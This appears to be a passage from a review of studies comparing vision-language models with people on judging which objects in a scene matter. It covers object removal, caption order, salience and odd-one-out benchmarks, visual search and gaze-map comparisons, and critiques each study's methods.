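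Wen and colleagues also compared the full ranking of objects in each scene using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of object pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.58 between people and 0.37 to 0.51 between models and people. If there are no ties, people ordered 79% of pairs the same way as other people, and models ordered 69% to 76% of pairs the same way as people.

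Some scenes have no clear critical object even for people. To test whether such scenes explain the gap, the researchers repeatedly drew one person's description for each version of a scene and checked whether these single descriptions gave the same critical object as all the descriptions combined. They then sorted the scenes into quarters by how often the two results matched.

| How often single descriptions gave the group's critical object | Models' average match | People's match |
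|---|---|---|
| 23–46% of draws | 34% | 29% |
| 46–64% | 51% | 65% |
| 64–85% | 74% | 99% |
| 85–100% | 92% | 100% |

In the least certain quarter of scenes, people and models match the target equally often, and neither does much better than guessing. In the other three quarters, people match it more often than models do. The gap is widest, at 25 points, in the third row, where the group's choice was quite stable and the models still missed it a quarter of the time.

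The exact percentages may be slightly biased, because the researchers used the same descriptions to sort the scenes and to score the people. Scenes on which these participants happened to agree ended up in the lower rows of the table. A new group would probably score slightly below 99% and 100% in those rows, and slightly above 29% in the top row. This bias seems unlikely to account for a gap of 25 points.

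### Large, central and conspicuous things

To find out why the models picked other objects, Wen and colleagues correlated the scores of all 1,306 erased objects with four attributes. They measured an object's size by the area of its outline and its centrality by its closeness to the middle of the picture. They calculated its salience with an older algorithm that responds to contrasts in brightness, colour and orientation. The fourth attribute was whether the object was a person, which they determined by having GPT-5.4 sort the object labels into people and everything else.

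All four attributes mattered to the human descriptions, but the models depended more than people did on size, centrality and contrast, and less on whether the object was a person. People therefore share the models' bias toward large and central objects, but to a lesser degree. Spain and Perona had already found that distance from the centre was the best single predictor of what people list first, so a model that ignored position would also match people poorly.

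Of the four attributes tested, size seems most likely to explain the gap. The more a model's dependence on size exceeded people's, the further it tended to fall short of human agreement, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 19 models (p = 0.021). The corresponding correlations for contrast (−0.37), centrality (−0.23) and people (−0.15) could easily be due to chance. The result for size isn't very firm either, because a p-value of 0.021 would not be significant after the usual correction for testing four attributes. The 19 models also come from only six families, so they are not 19 independent cases. And large objects are often conspicuous as well, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to size alone.

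Salience alone doesn't explain the models' choices. Wen and colleagues ran the same test on two programs trained on outlines that people had drawn around salient objects. The better one, U²-Net, picked the critical object in at most 48% of scenes, while the weakest vision-language model did so in 57%. Maps of one model's internal attention did even worse, and objects that ranked high on these maps tended to rank low in the model's own descriptions.

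Wen and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, though their experiment doesn't test this. Image encoders learn from pictures with one large, central subject, and captions from the internet mostly name that subject. An encoder may therefore represent a small object at the edge too weakly, and even if it doesn't, the language model has learned to describe the large one. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines the encoder's role using CLIP, the type of encoder in LLaVA, and artificial grids of objects that separate the effect of position from other factors. People also have a centre bias, partly because photographers put important things there and partly because viewers habitually look there first. A model trained on photographs could learn the photographers' part of this bias even though it has no viewing habits.

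It is harder to explain why erasing a person from a scene changed the models' descriptions less than it changed human ones. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, found that animate beings are prominent in captions in all 31 languages they studied, and a model that learns from human captions should pick up that preference. Wen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models may mention people less often even before the edit, or they may go on describing people who are no longer there. These faults would need different fixes in a household robot, and the published scores can't distinguish them. Counting how often each model mentions a person before and after the edit would show which explanation is right.

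### Checks on the editing and the measure

Removing an object with an image editor can also change other parts of the scene. In one scene, erasing a television also erased the pink glow of its lights on the wall. If removing larger objects causes more of these changes, the apparent effect of object size could come from the editing.

Wen and colleagues checked this in two ways. They remade all 1,306 edits with MAT, an older program that works on a different principle, and the gap and the four differences remained. They also measured how much each Nano Banana 2 picture had changed outside the erased area. These changes were only weakly related to the object's size, with a correlation of −0.17 between size and how well the rest of the picture was preserved, and they affected people and models about equally. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano, which depended on the changes less than people did, so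 the changes can't explain why it depended more on size.

The choice of embedding model also mattered little. Two alternatives ranked the objects in nearly the same order as Jasper, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, and the gap persisted with both. However, the difference in dependence on contrast is the least secure of the four, because fewer vision-language models differed reliably from people when one of the alternatives was used.

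Scores from three embedding models could all be similar and still not reflect what a reader would call a change of meaning. Murlidaran and Eckstein had relied on human raters instead. A later study from the same laboratory, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), collected ratings of pairs of descriptions from 20 people and from GPT and Gemini. The two models' ratings correlated better with individual people's ratings than those people's ratings did with one another. This is encouraging for automatic scoring, but it supports using GPT and Gemini as raters, which Wen and colleagues did not do.

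That study also has a different target. Fifty people ranked 20 human descriptions of each picture, and the top-ranked description became the standard for judging all the others. A model scores well there by resembling the description people like best, which need not be the one most people would write. The object-removal study compares each model's descriptions before and after the edit, and then compares the rankings. It never compares a model's sentence with a person's, so a model can get full marks even if its style is very unlike a person's.

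### One description or five

The models wrote their five descriptions at their default sampling settings, which add some randomness. Wen and colleagues then reran seven open models with greedy decoding, which produces the same sentence every time, and agreement with people dropped significantly. They conclude that models need variety in their output to approximate the spread of human responses.

The drop under greedy decoding may reflect noise in single descriptions more than a change in what the model selects. The researchers don't rule this out. Greedy decoding leaves one description before an object is removed and one after, so each score rests on one comparison instead of 25. If the model happens to swap "sitting" for "relaxing" after the sofa disappears, there are no other comparisons to average out that accident, and it can be enough to reorder the objects. Single human descriptions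 are noisy too. When the researchers used one per picture to sort the scenes by certainty, the resulting critical object matched the group's only about 64% of the time in the middle scene, even though the group included those same descriptions. Comparing greedy decoding with a single sampled description would separate the effect of noise from a difference in selection.

The distinction hardly matters to someone using such a model. A phone app or a robot normally reads out only one description, and that description's agreement with people may well be lower than the 57% to 65% that the models reached with five descriptions.

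### Two limits on the comparison

Wen and colleagues gave people and models the same two-sentence prompt, and they describe the task instruction as identical. But only the participants also read that a description should explain what is happening and be concise, and only they saw three sample pictures with suitable descriptions before they began.

Samples like these show a writer how much detail to give and what to leave out. They probably made the participants' sentences more alike, which would raise the 73%. If the samples described people doing things, they could also have increased the participants' preference for mentioning people. The researchers also removed about 2% of the human sentences for being too unlike the others, but didn't filter the models' sentences this way. Neither step looks large enough to create the whole gap, but nobody has measured their effects. Giving the models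 the same three samples would be an easy way to test the samples' effect.

The second limit is that the study used a single prompt, which asked for a one-sentence summary. A summary that short has to leave out most of the scene. The models may have dropped the small things for that reason, and might have kept them if asked a different question. *Humans vs. AI*, which compared descriptions across several tasks, suggests that the question matters. The average cosine distance between human and AI descriptions was 0.22 when the task was to name the kind of scene or its objects, 0.23 for emotional tasks, and 0.29 when the task was to say what one could do in the place.

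The last result surprised the researchers, because people are quick to see what a place allows them to do. They suggest that people find these possibilities so obvious that they describe them only briefly, which leaves models little to learn from. A related study, *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026), compares 18 models with more than 2,000 people to test whether pictures and text can teach the full richness of human scene understanding to a system that has never had a body. Neither study erased objects, so how the question affects a model's critical object is still unknown.

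### Order and grammar in captions

At about the same time, researchers at the University of Edinburgh reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They examined how early a caption mentions a thing and how prominent its grammatical role is. For example, "a woman is holding an umbrella" and "an umbrella covers a woman" could describe the same picture, but the first caption mentions the woman first and makes her the subject, while the second does this with the umbrella.

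Tavakoli (2017) had already asked how well people's and captioning models' descriptions agree with salience, and treated noun order as evidence. The Edinburgh researchers use "salience" more broadly, to include perceptual properties such as an object's relative size, inherent ones such as being alive, and relational ones such as being in someone's hand. They related all three to order of mention and grammatical role in human and AI captions of natural images, and found strong correlations between the models and the people.

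A second experiment built on this result and tested only models. It used pairs of edited pictures in which one object was more salient in one version than in the other. EdinburghNLP's *Editing Images to Probe Salience Effects on Human and AI Descriptions* lists a set of such pairs with about 1,090 rows. When an object had more perceptual or relational salience, the models named it earlier and gave it a more prominent role. The size of this effect depended on the type of object, and living beings showed a different pattern from other types.

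Both studies can be right, because a strong correlation over many objects still allows different choices in a particular scene. In the earlier example, people and models might both give the sofa 3 points for size and 0 for its part in the action, and the cake 1 and 3. People who add the points would put the cake ahead, 4 to 3, while a model that counts size double would put the sofa ahead, 6 to 5. The two sets of totals would still correlate strongly over hundreds of pictures, because in most pictures the largest object is also the one doing something.

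The studies also measure different things, such as the order and grammar of a caption or whether it changes when an object is removed from the image. If a model writes "a man fishing from a pier" and still writes it after the rod is removed, its caption resembles a person's in order and grammar, but the removal test shows that the rod had no effect on it.

Models are likely to mention things in an order similar to people's because they learned from captions that people wrote. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that these captions omit what people habitually leave unsaid, and that collecting more of them does not solve the problem. Someone who sees six cats will usually write "a group of cats" unless the number matters, and people tend to leave out where things are and when they happen. A model can copy these habits and the usual order of nouns without assessing what matters in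 a particular picture.

The order and length of a description can reflect habits that have little to do with importance, and anyone who judges importance by them has to allow for this. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared models' left-to-right and right-to-left descriptions of paired object pictures. For InternVL2-8B, the left-to-right version was clearly longer in 80% of cases, and it was 473 characters longer on average over all cases. Asking for the answer in a fixed data format made the lengths more balanced, especially for commercial models.

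The removal results also cast some doubt on the Edinburgh group's decision to use models in place of people. If models depend on size more than people do, an experiment that varies perceptual salience and tests only models may overstate how much salience moves an object toward the start of human captions. The direction of the effect is probably right, because people's descriptions also depended on size.

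### Captions in order of importance

The order of a description matters in practice for some users. A person with low vision may step off the kerb before hearing about the traffic light if the description starts with the pedestrians and the parked cars. In *Focus Where It Counts*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a version of LLaVA for people with low vision and put it on a pair of smart glasses. They prompt the model to describe the scene "from the most important object to the least important object".

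The prompt, however, is a smaller part of the system than the training, which adds salience cues in two ways. First, the researchers ran photographs through QAGNet, a program trained on people's fixations to rank objects by salience. Another model then wrote new captions that named the objects in exactly that order, and the researchers used these as training examples. Second, they attached QAGNet to LLaVA itself, so that the language model receives salience features alongside the usual visual ones. They call the result Salience-LLaVA.

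They score a caption by how much of the reference order it preserves. If $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference list and $W_{\text{cap}}$ the sequence of words in the caption, then

$$\mathrm{SCMI} = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(W_{\text{ref}},W_{\text{cap}})|}{|W_{\text{ref}}|}$$

where LCS is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In one street scene, a human annotator ranked the crosswalk first, then the traffic light, the people and the bicycle. Counting first mentions only, ordinary LLaVA named the people, the crosswalk, the traffic light and the bicycle. Three of the four are in the right order, so the caption scores 0.75. That is rather generous to a caption that opens with the wrong thing, given that the purpose is to say the most urgent thing first.

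| Source of the pictures | LLaVA | LLaVA trained on the new captions | Salience-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Flickr | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| VizWiz (taken by people with impaired vision) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new captions, and less from the added salience features. Liang and colleagues also conclude that prompting alone is not enough, because Qwen3.6 scored only 0.50, 0.58 and 0.63 on the three sets when given the same instruction and two worked examples.

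The test does not fully support that conclusion, because QAGNet produced the reference order and is also built into Salience-LLaVA. Qwen3.6 had only two examples from which to infer that order, yet it scored close to the retrained LLaVA on COCO and slightly above it on VizWiz. When the researchers replaced QAGNet with two other salience programs, the order scores fell on all three sets. They interpret this as a sign that the other programs follow human priorities less closely, but the drop would also be expected if the score measures agreement with QAGNet.

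QAGNet's ranking should match what low-vision users want. Four men with low vision each looked at 30 of the pictures and ranked the three objects they found most important. Their choices agreed with the automatic ranking at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result, but only four people took part, and they may have been steered by the description by GPT-5 and the list of candidate objects that came with each picture.

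The training signal also doesn't match the purpose. Liang and colleagues point out that sighted people disregard ground-level obstacles that someone with impaired vision could trip over. Yet the researchers rank objects with a program trained on where people look, so a kerb that nobody looks at will rank low.

In a pilot with the glasses, two participants picked the three objects that mattered most for understanding indoor scenes and street crossings. Their choices agreed with the spoken descriptions at a kappa of 0.62. They chose from the captured image, so the pilot didn't test whether hearing the important objects first helps people cross a street.

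## Tests of which object stands out

The captions for the smart glasses followed a ranking of objects that a program had learned from people's gaze. HVSBench, named after the human visual system, tests whether vision-language models produce similar rankings without that training. Lin, Ye and colleagues created it in *Do MLLMs Exhibit Human-like Perceptual Behaviors?* by turning existing records of human gaze and salience into more than 85,000 questions. The best models do better than guessing but much worse than people. Results are more mixed on simpler pictures, such as grids in which one shape has a different colour. Some models notice odd colours almost as reliably as people do but miss most small differences in size.

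### From fixations to questions

HVSBench has 13 types of question, seven about objects and six about the path of people's gaze. The questions about prominence and order use SIFR, a set of 8,389 pictures with 52,173 marked objects. Its makers grouped people's fixations into clusters and applied a threshold to decide which objects were salient. The questions about the number of prominent objects also use SIS10K, a set of 10,300 pictures with each salient object marked.

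HVSBench bases the correct order on where people looked rather than on what they said mattered, so a model can give a different order and still pick the relevant element.

Here is one question of each kind, with the answers of three models from 2024.

| Question | Right answer | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which one is the most salient object?" (five options) | C | B | C | E |
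| "How many salient objects are there in the following image?" | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| "Please rank the saliency of these objects." (three objects) | ABC | CAB | C | BAC |

Each letter stands for a box, which the model receives as numbers. Option C in the first question is "0.29, 0.13, 0.44, 0.47", a box that starts 29% of the way across the picture and 13% of the way down, and ends 44% across and 47% down. On the ordering question, only a completely correct answer counts, so LLaVA-OneVision, which swapped the first two objects, and Qwen2-VL, which gave a single letter, both score zero.

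### Older and newer models

Ten people and 13 now-outdated models took the test. The 2026 version of the benchmark adds newer models, mostly from 2025.

| | Overall | Most prominent object | Number of prominent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Guessing | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
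| GPT-5 mini | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The two Gemini models share a row because their published scores are identical to four decimals in every column. The match is almost certainly a copying error, and the scores could belong to either model.

People scored 0.77, which is the ceiling for human agreement on this test. Even when asked for the most salient object, they often chose a different one from the object that drew the most fixations. The number of prominent objects is also uncertain, because it depends on how conspicuous something must be to count.

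The best newer score for identifying the most prominent object is 56% of the way from guessing to human performance. In the object-removal study by Wen and colleagues, models got between two thirds and five sixths of the way. The top scores on HVSBench have risen slowly. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 0.50 on prominence, and Qwen3-VL-235B, a generation later and about three times the size, scored 0.51.

Some very low scores are weak evidence about how well a model judges salience. The smallest Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters, found the most prominent object in 2% of cases, while picking a letter at random would be right in 20%. It must often have failed to give a usable letter. MiniGPT4-v2 scored below the guessing rate overall because it often refused or gave irrelevant replies.

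### Reading boxes or judging salience

Part of the gap may come from how the boxes are presented. A model given a box as four decimal coordinates has to work out which object is inside it before judging how salient that object is, and a mistake at this step looks the same in the results as a different judgment of salience. Someone who sees the boxes drawn on the picture doesn't need this step.

HVSBench allows a partial check because two of its ranking tasks each have a version with boxes and a version with words. In one task, the model picks the more salient of two objects. In the other, it decides whether an object is the most, second most or third most salient. These averages use the published scores of 25 models and count the duplicated Gemini row once.

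| Task | Guessing | Objects given as boxes | Objects given in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| More salient of two objects | 50% | 63% | 64% |
| Rank of one object | 33% | 38% | 46% |

Using words instead of box coordinates improved the scores of 21 of the 25 models on the second task, and GPT-4o's score rose from 34% to 47%. With two objects, 13 models did better with words and 12 with boxes. The coordinates therefore explain some of the errors, but models still got only 64% of the named pairs right, when guessing would get 50%.

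The two versions use different objects, so their scores aren't directly comparable. If the options are "the animal" and "the person", a model can guess from the words alone that people usually attract more attention. That should make the worded version easier, so using coordinates may lower scores by less than the difference in the table. The human score for ranking, 70%, covers all five ranking questions, so we don't know how well people do on named pairs.

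GPT-4o wrongly judged a van to be the most salient object in a picture of a van and three people. When Lin and colleagues asked why, it replied that the van's "size and central positioning make it visually dominant", and that the person beside the van was smaller and therefore secondary. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o relies too much on size and position and neglects social cues. In another picture, GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision all ranked an animal as more salient than a person, although viewers had looked more at the person. That question named both the animal and the person, so the models can't have gone wrong by misreading coordinates.

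GPT-4o's explanation fits what Wen and colleagues found when they erased objects, but it is weak evidence on its own. A model writes its explanation after its answer, and "it is large and central" would sound plausible whether or not size determined the answer. GPT-4o may also have taken "salient" to mean large and central, which is also relevant to the researchers' separate trials with hints and captions.

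### Naming what makes an object odd

In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested something simpler than ranking the objects in a busy photograph, which involves many judgements at once. Their benchmark, SalBench, uses pictures in which one object differs from a group of similar ones. It has 2,514 artificial pictures, each a seven-by-seven grid in which one shape has a different colour, orientation or size. It also has 2,001 photographs, in which the odd object can differ in several of seven features: colour, orientation, size, focus, shape, location and pattern.

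In the basic task, the model gets the list of features and must "identify the feature(s) in which one object notably differs from the others". It doesn't have to say which object is odd. Identifying the feature is harder than it sounds, because someone may spot a striped cushion among plain red ones at once and still hesitate over whether it differs in pattern, colour or both.

The main score is the average F1 over the features. For feature $f$, let $TP_f$ be the number of pictures where the model correctly names it, $FP_f$ the number where it names it wrongly, and $FN_f$ the number where it leaves it out. With seven features, the score is

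$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_f \frac{2\,TP_f}{2\,TP_f+FP_f+FN_f}$$

Each feature counts equally in the average, however rare it is. Colour is part of the difference in 84% of the photographs and the whole difference in 37%. A program that always answered "colour" would be right about colour in 84% of the photographs and wrong in 16%, for an F1 of 168/184, or 91%, on that feature. It would score zero on the other six features, so its average F1 would be 13%, but it would still give exactly the right set of features for 37% of the photographs.

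The scores below are for models given no examples in the prompt. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the two sets.

| Model | Photographs, average F1 | Photographs, exactly right | Grids, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 48% | 41% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 45% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 42% | 14% | 89% |
| Molmo-72B | 41% | 19% | 83% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 25% | 11% | 16% |
| Idefics2-8B | 20% | 37% | 64% |
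| Always "colour" | 13% | 37% | 16% |

The paper's title is based on GPT-4o's 48%, but the model's results varied widely by feature. Its F1 was 96% for colour, 52% for shape and orientation, and between 30% and 36% for the other features. The 96% is only five points above what a model would get by answering "colour" every time. The models rank differently on exact match, where Idefics2-8B comes third, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B, apparently because it answered little besides "colour".

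Dahou and colleagues describe the differences as obvious to people but report scores only for models. They also concede that people find differences in focus hard to identify. Without a human score on the same features, the 48% figure doesn't show how far a model is from human vision.

They also told the models where the odd object was. GPT-4o's score on the photographs stayed at 47% when the prompt gave coordinates and fell to 43% when a red box marked the object. Claude Sonnet's score rose from 48% to 51% with coordinates and 54% with the red box. If the models had failed mainly because they hadn't noticed the object, pointing it out should have helped much more, so describing the difference seems to be the harder part.

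### How large the difference has to be

On the grids, both models were much more accurate when the odd shape differed strongly from the rest. GPT-4o named size correctly in 93% of cases when the odd shape was far larger or smaller than the others, but in only 37% when the sizes were close. For colour, its accuracy fell from almost 100% for large differences to 66% for small ones. Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 92% to 50% for size and from 100% to 55% for colour.

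Orientation seems to be an exception, because GPT-4o was right in 96% of the easy cases and 99% of the hard ones, where the rotation was smaller. Smaller rotations are unlikely to be easier to see. GPT-4o probably answered "orientation" when it saw no difference, which would be correct on the hardest rotated shapes. A calculation from the published scores supports this explanation. GPT-4o named orientation in about 97% of the grids where it was the answer, but its F1 for orientation was only 86%, which implies that about 22% of its "orientation" answers were wrong. That is roughly 240 wrong answers, close to the number of grids on which it missed a difference in colour or size.

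*OddGridBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the human comparison that SalBench lacks. Each of its 1,400 test pictures shows a grid of five to nine rows and columns filled with copies of one icon, with one copy slightly altered. In the size condition, for example, the odd icon is only 5 to 15% larger or smaller than the rest. The model has to report the odd icon's position. Three trained people judged a sample of 350 pictures.

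| | Colour | Size | Rotation | Position in its cell | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 69% | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85% | 40% | 53% | 39% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 10% | 26% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 10% | 21% | 5% | 29% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last column also includes pictures in which the icon differs in two, three or four ways at once. These are easier for people and for most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 88% of the pictures with all four differences, and people were right on 98%. The best models come close to people when the icon differs in colour or in several ways at once, but fall far behind when the only difference is a small one in size or position.

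Some of the errors come from reporting the icon's position, as may also happen in HVSBench. When Weng and colleagues rescored four models, allowing some error in position, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 49% to 61% and Qwen3-VL-4B from 52% to 74%. That brought Qwen3-VL-4B almost level with the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, at 75%. The two Qwen models therefore differed mostly in how exactly they stated the row and column, and little in how often they noticed the icon.

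### Searching for a known target

Psychologists have long studied attention by having people look for a target among distractors. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) explains why this method also suits models whose inner workings are hidden. People quickly find a single red square among blue squares, however many blue squares there are, an effect called pop-out. If red circles are added, people need both colour and shape to identify the target. This is called a conjunction search, and it usually takes longer as the number of objects grows.

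Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same pictures to 1,250 people and three small Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B). The task was to say whether a picture contained a solid yellow square or, in scenes drawn with depth, a solid yellow cube. Each picture held between 4 and 256 objects, and half of the pictures contained the target. The study used nine kinds of distractor sets, from plain blue circles to a mixture of objects that shared the target's colour, shape or surface texture.

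The models reproduced several classic effects. When the target was the only yellow object, they made errors in fewer than 5% of cases, even among 256 objects. When the target shared its colour with some distractors and its shape with others, errors increased with the number of objects and reached 40 to 50% in the most varied displays. An odd texture was harder for both people and models to detect than an odd colour or shape.

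Across all 18 combinations of distractor set and flat or deep scene, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. The models' error rates also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the time people took. These figures compare only the order of difficulty, so people and models could still differ widely in how often they fail. The displays also range from a single yellow square among blue ones to a threefold conjunction, so many systems that confuse similar things would probably find them difficult in a similar order.

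People answered more slowly and more accurately when the target was absent. In difficult displays, the models instead tended to give one answer whether or not the target was there. In the hardest conjunction search with depth, they missed the target in up to 79% of the pictures that contained it but almost never reported it when it was absent. In an easier conjunction search, they made the opposite error and often reported a target that wasn't there.

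Adding blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people and harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues think people ignored everything blue and checked only the yellow objects, which were now fewer. The models they tested answered without reasoning steps and could not look again to check the remaining candidates. Models that reason before answering, or zoom in on parts of a picture, might do better.

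### Whether the findings conflict

The two tests agree where they overlap, although the SalBench paper's title suggests that models can't see the obvious and the search study finds them human-like. GPT-4o named a clear colour difference in almost every grid, and the small Google models found a lone yellow square just as dependably. Most of the poor SalBench results come from photographs with several differences at once or from grids with small differences, whereas the search study used bright yellow and blue.

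The tasks also differ in what the model is told beforehand. In the search study, it is told to look for something yellow and square. In SalBench and OddGridBench, the prompt doesn't say which feature is odd, so the model has to compare the objects with one another. This is closer to what people mean by something standing out. Finding a described target and noticing an undescribed one are separate abilities, so a model that scores well on the first may not do well on the second.

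None of these results transfers directly to everyday scenes, where something can be relevant without having an unusual colour or size, such as a woman lying on a bathroom floor. LLaVA 1.6 34B matched people's answers most often in the home study, yet scored 2.7% on OddGridBench, where guessing gives 2.4%. A model can evidently name what matters in some home scenes without being able to find an odd icon, perhaps because it recognises familiar objects and events and doesn't need to compare them closely.

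Comparing details closely matters when the relevant object is only slightly out of the ordinary, such as a pan handle turned outwards or a glass too close to the edge of a table. The OddGridBench results for size and position suggest that models may overlook such things, but nobody has tested this with pairs of real photographs.

When a display in the search study became too complex, the models often settled on "absent" or "present" regardless of what it contained. The many "none" answers from the Mistral version of LLaVA in the home study may also have been a default when the task was hard, rather than a judgement that nothing mattered. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models, but it would be easy to test by adding clutter to the same home scene and counting how often the answer changes to "none".

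## Where people look, and where models point or attend

HVSBench turns people's fixations into multiple-choice questions. Other researchers compare the whole gaze map, which shows how much viewers looked at each part of a picture, with a map from a model. Some make the model's map by asking the model to predict where people will look and plotting the points it gives. Others make it from the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how much each patch of the image contributes when the model writes each word.

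A model's prediction depends on the prompt, as its other answers do. Attention weights are part of the calculation behind an answer, but an image patch can have a large weight without affecting the answer much. Neither a map of predictions nor a map of attention weights directly shows what anyone considers relevant.

### Asking a model to predict gaze

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded the gaze of ten students as they looked at 33 scenes for ten seconds each. The scenes included streets, corridors and parks, and only some contained hazards such as vehicles or obstacles. The researchers gave GPT-4o each picture, and it returned a list of points with coordinates and weights. They blurred these points into a heatmap and compared it with the viewers' average heatmap. They did the same with Gemini Pro,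 Gemini Flash and Claude.

They used four measures:

- Correlation compares the two maps pixel by pixel. It is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where people looked. Chance is 0.
- AUC is the probability that the model's map gives a higher value to a pixel people looked at than to one they didn't. Chance is 0.5.
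- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's map matches the distribution of people's gaze. Lower is better, and the penalty is heavy where people looked a lot and the model predicted almost nothing.

| Model | Correlation | NSS | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 2.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 2.02 |
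| Claude | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 2.35 |

Gemini Pro did best on the first three measures and worst on the fourth. It probably placed its points well but gave too little weight to other areas people looked at. Results also varied widely between pictures. GPT-4o's correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, and it tended to do best when the risky content was in one well-defined place.

NSS and AUC normally use the exact spots where people's eyes rested, as Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) explain in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* Wang and Vallejo instead counted every pixel where the average heatmap exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel at the faint edge of a looked-at area therefore counts as much as one in the middle, and the scores are only loosely comparable with published ones. Wang and Vallejo mention that people typically score between 1 and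 3 on NSS when predicting one another, but they didn't calculate this human ceiling for their own ten viewers.

Viewing time also matters. In the best-known image set of the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* (Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues), which ranks programs that predict gaze, 39 people viewed each picture for three seconds. In ten seconds, people have time to find the main event and then look over the rest of the scene. A map of all ten seconds mixes the two, so it is a weaker measure of what viewers thought important.

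### What the prompt gave away

The prompt told the model to act as a "visual-saliency expert" and predict the gaze of many observers. It also told the model what such an expert would answer, assigning weights of 0.7 to 1.0 to points on "faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals, readable text/signs" and 0.1 to 0.2 to points on empty sky and blank walls. It instructed the model to favour the centre slightly when nothing at the edges stood out, and to spread its points over all meaningful areas.

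These rules are sensible and draw on what researchers already know about gaze. But a model that follows them may score well because it can find faces and cars, even if it could not predict where people look without them. The scores still show how well each model followed the instructions and placed its coordinates. Testing the models on the same pictures without the list of priorities would show how much the list contributed.

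Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o where people would look during free viewing, and their prompt mentioned hazards as one item in a list. Yet they call the output "risk heatmaps" and conclude that GPT-4o can identify regions of potential risk. The human viewers weren't looking for risks either. They expected to choose the pictures they liked most and least afterwards, a task the researchers added to keep the viewers' attention off danger.

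The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have picked up people's tendency to notice threats. Their results can't show this, because they prompted the model to give hazards a high weight, and a car in the road may attract attention because it is large or central rather than because it is dangerous. They acknowledge that a proper test would need a neutral and a risky version of the same scene.

### How far the centre alone gets

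People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a map can score well without using the picture. Suppose fixations scatter evenly around the centre of an image one and a half times as wide as it is high, with a standard deviation of a quarter of its height. A map that is brightest in the middle would have an AUC of slightly over 0.75. Wang and Vallejo compare their AUC scores with the chance level of 0.5, but it would be much fairer to compare them with the score of a centre map.

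*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) did include a centre baseline. The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. For the "social" task, 27 of the students chose a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 described the scene as a whole. For each photograph, the researchers calculated the baseline by averaging everyone's gaze over the other 199. They also made maps from hand-drawn outlines of the people in each photograph, and from blobs placed on the faces.

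The scores below are shares of the human agreement ceiling, which is the average correlation between two individual participants' gaze maps.

| Map | Social task | Description task |
|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 74% | 94% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% |
| Blobs on faces | 87% | 79% |

When the task was to describe the scene, a map that ignored the photograph predicted a participant's gaze almost as well as another participant's gaze did. Part of the reason is that the map averages many people's gaze, which smooths out individual differences and can make it fairly easy to approach the accuracy of a prediction based on one other person.

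Two of the hints in Wang and Vallejo's prompt, people and the centre, correspond to the maps in the first two rows. Either could account for a good part of GPT-4o's score. We can't tell how much, because Christian and colleagues used different pictures and a different kind of correlation. We couldn't work it out from another image set's centre score either. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) found that programs trained to predict gaze on one image set did about 40% worse on another, and attributed close to 60% of that gap to biases specific to each set. Centre bias and the spread of fixations are among the settings that need adjusting for each set. But Wang and Vallejo could calculate a baseline from their own data by averaging the gaze on 32 of their pictures and testing how well that average predicts gaze on the 33rd.

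### The same pictures with two goals

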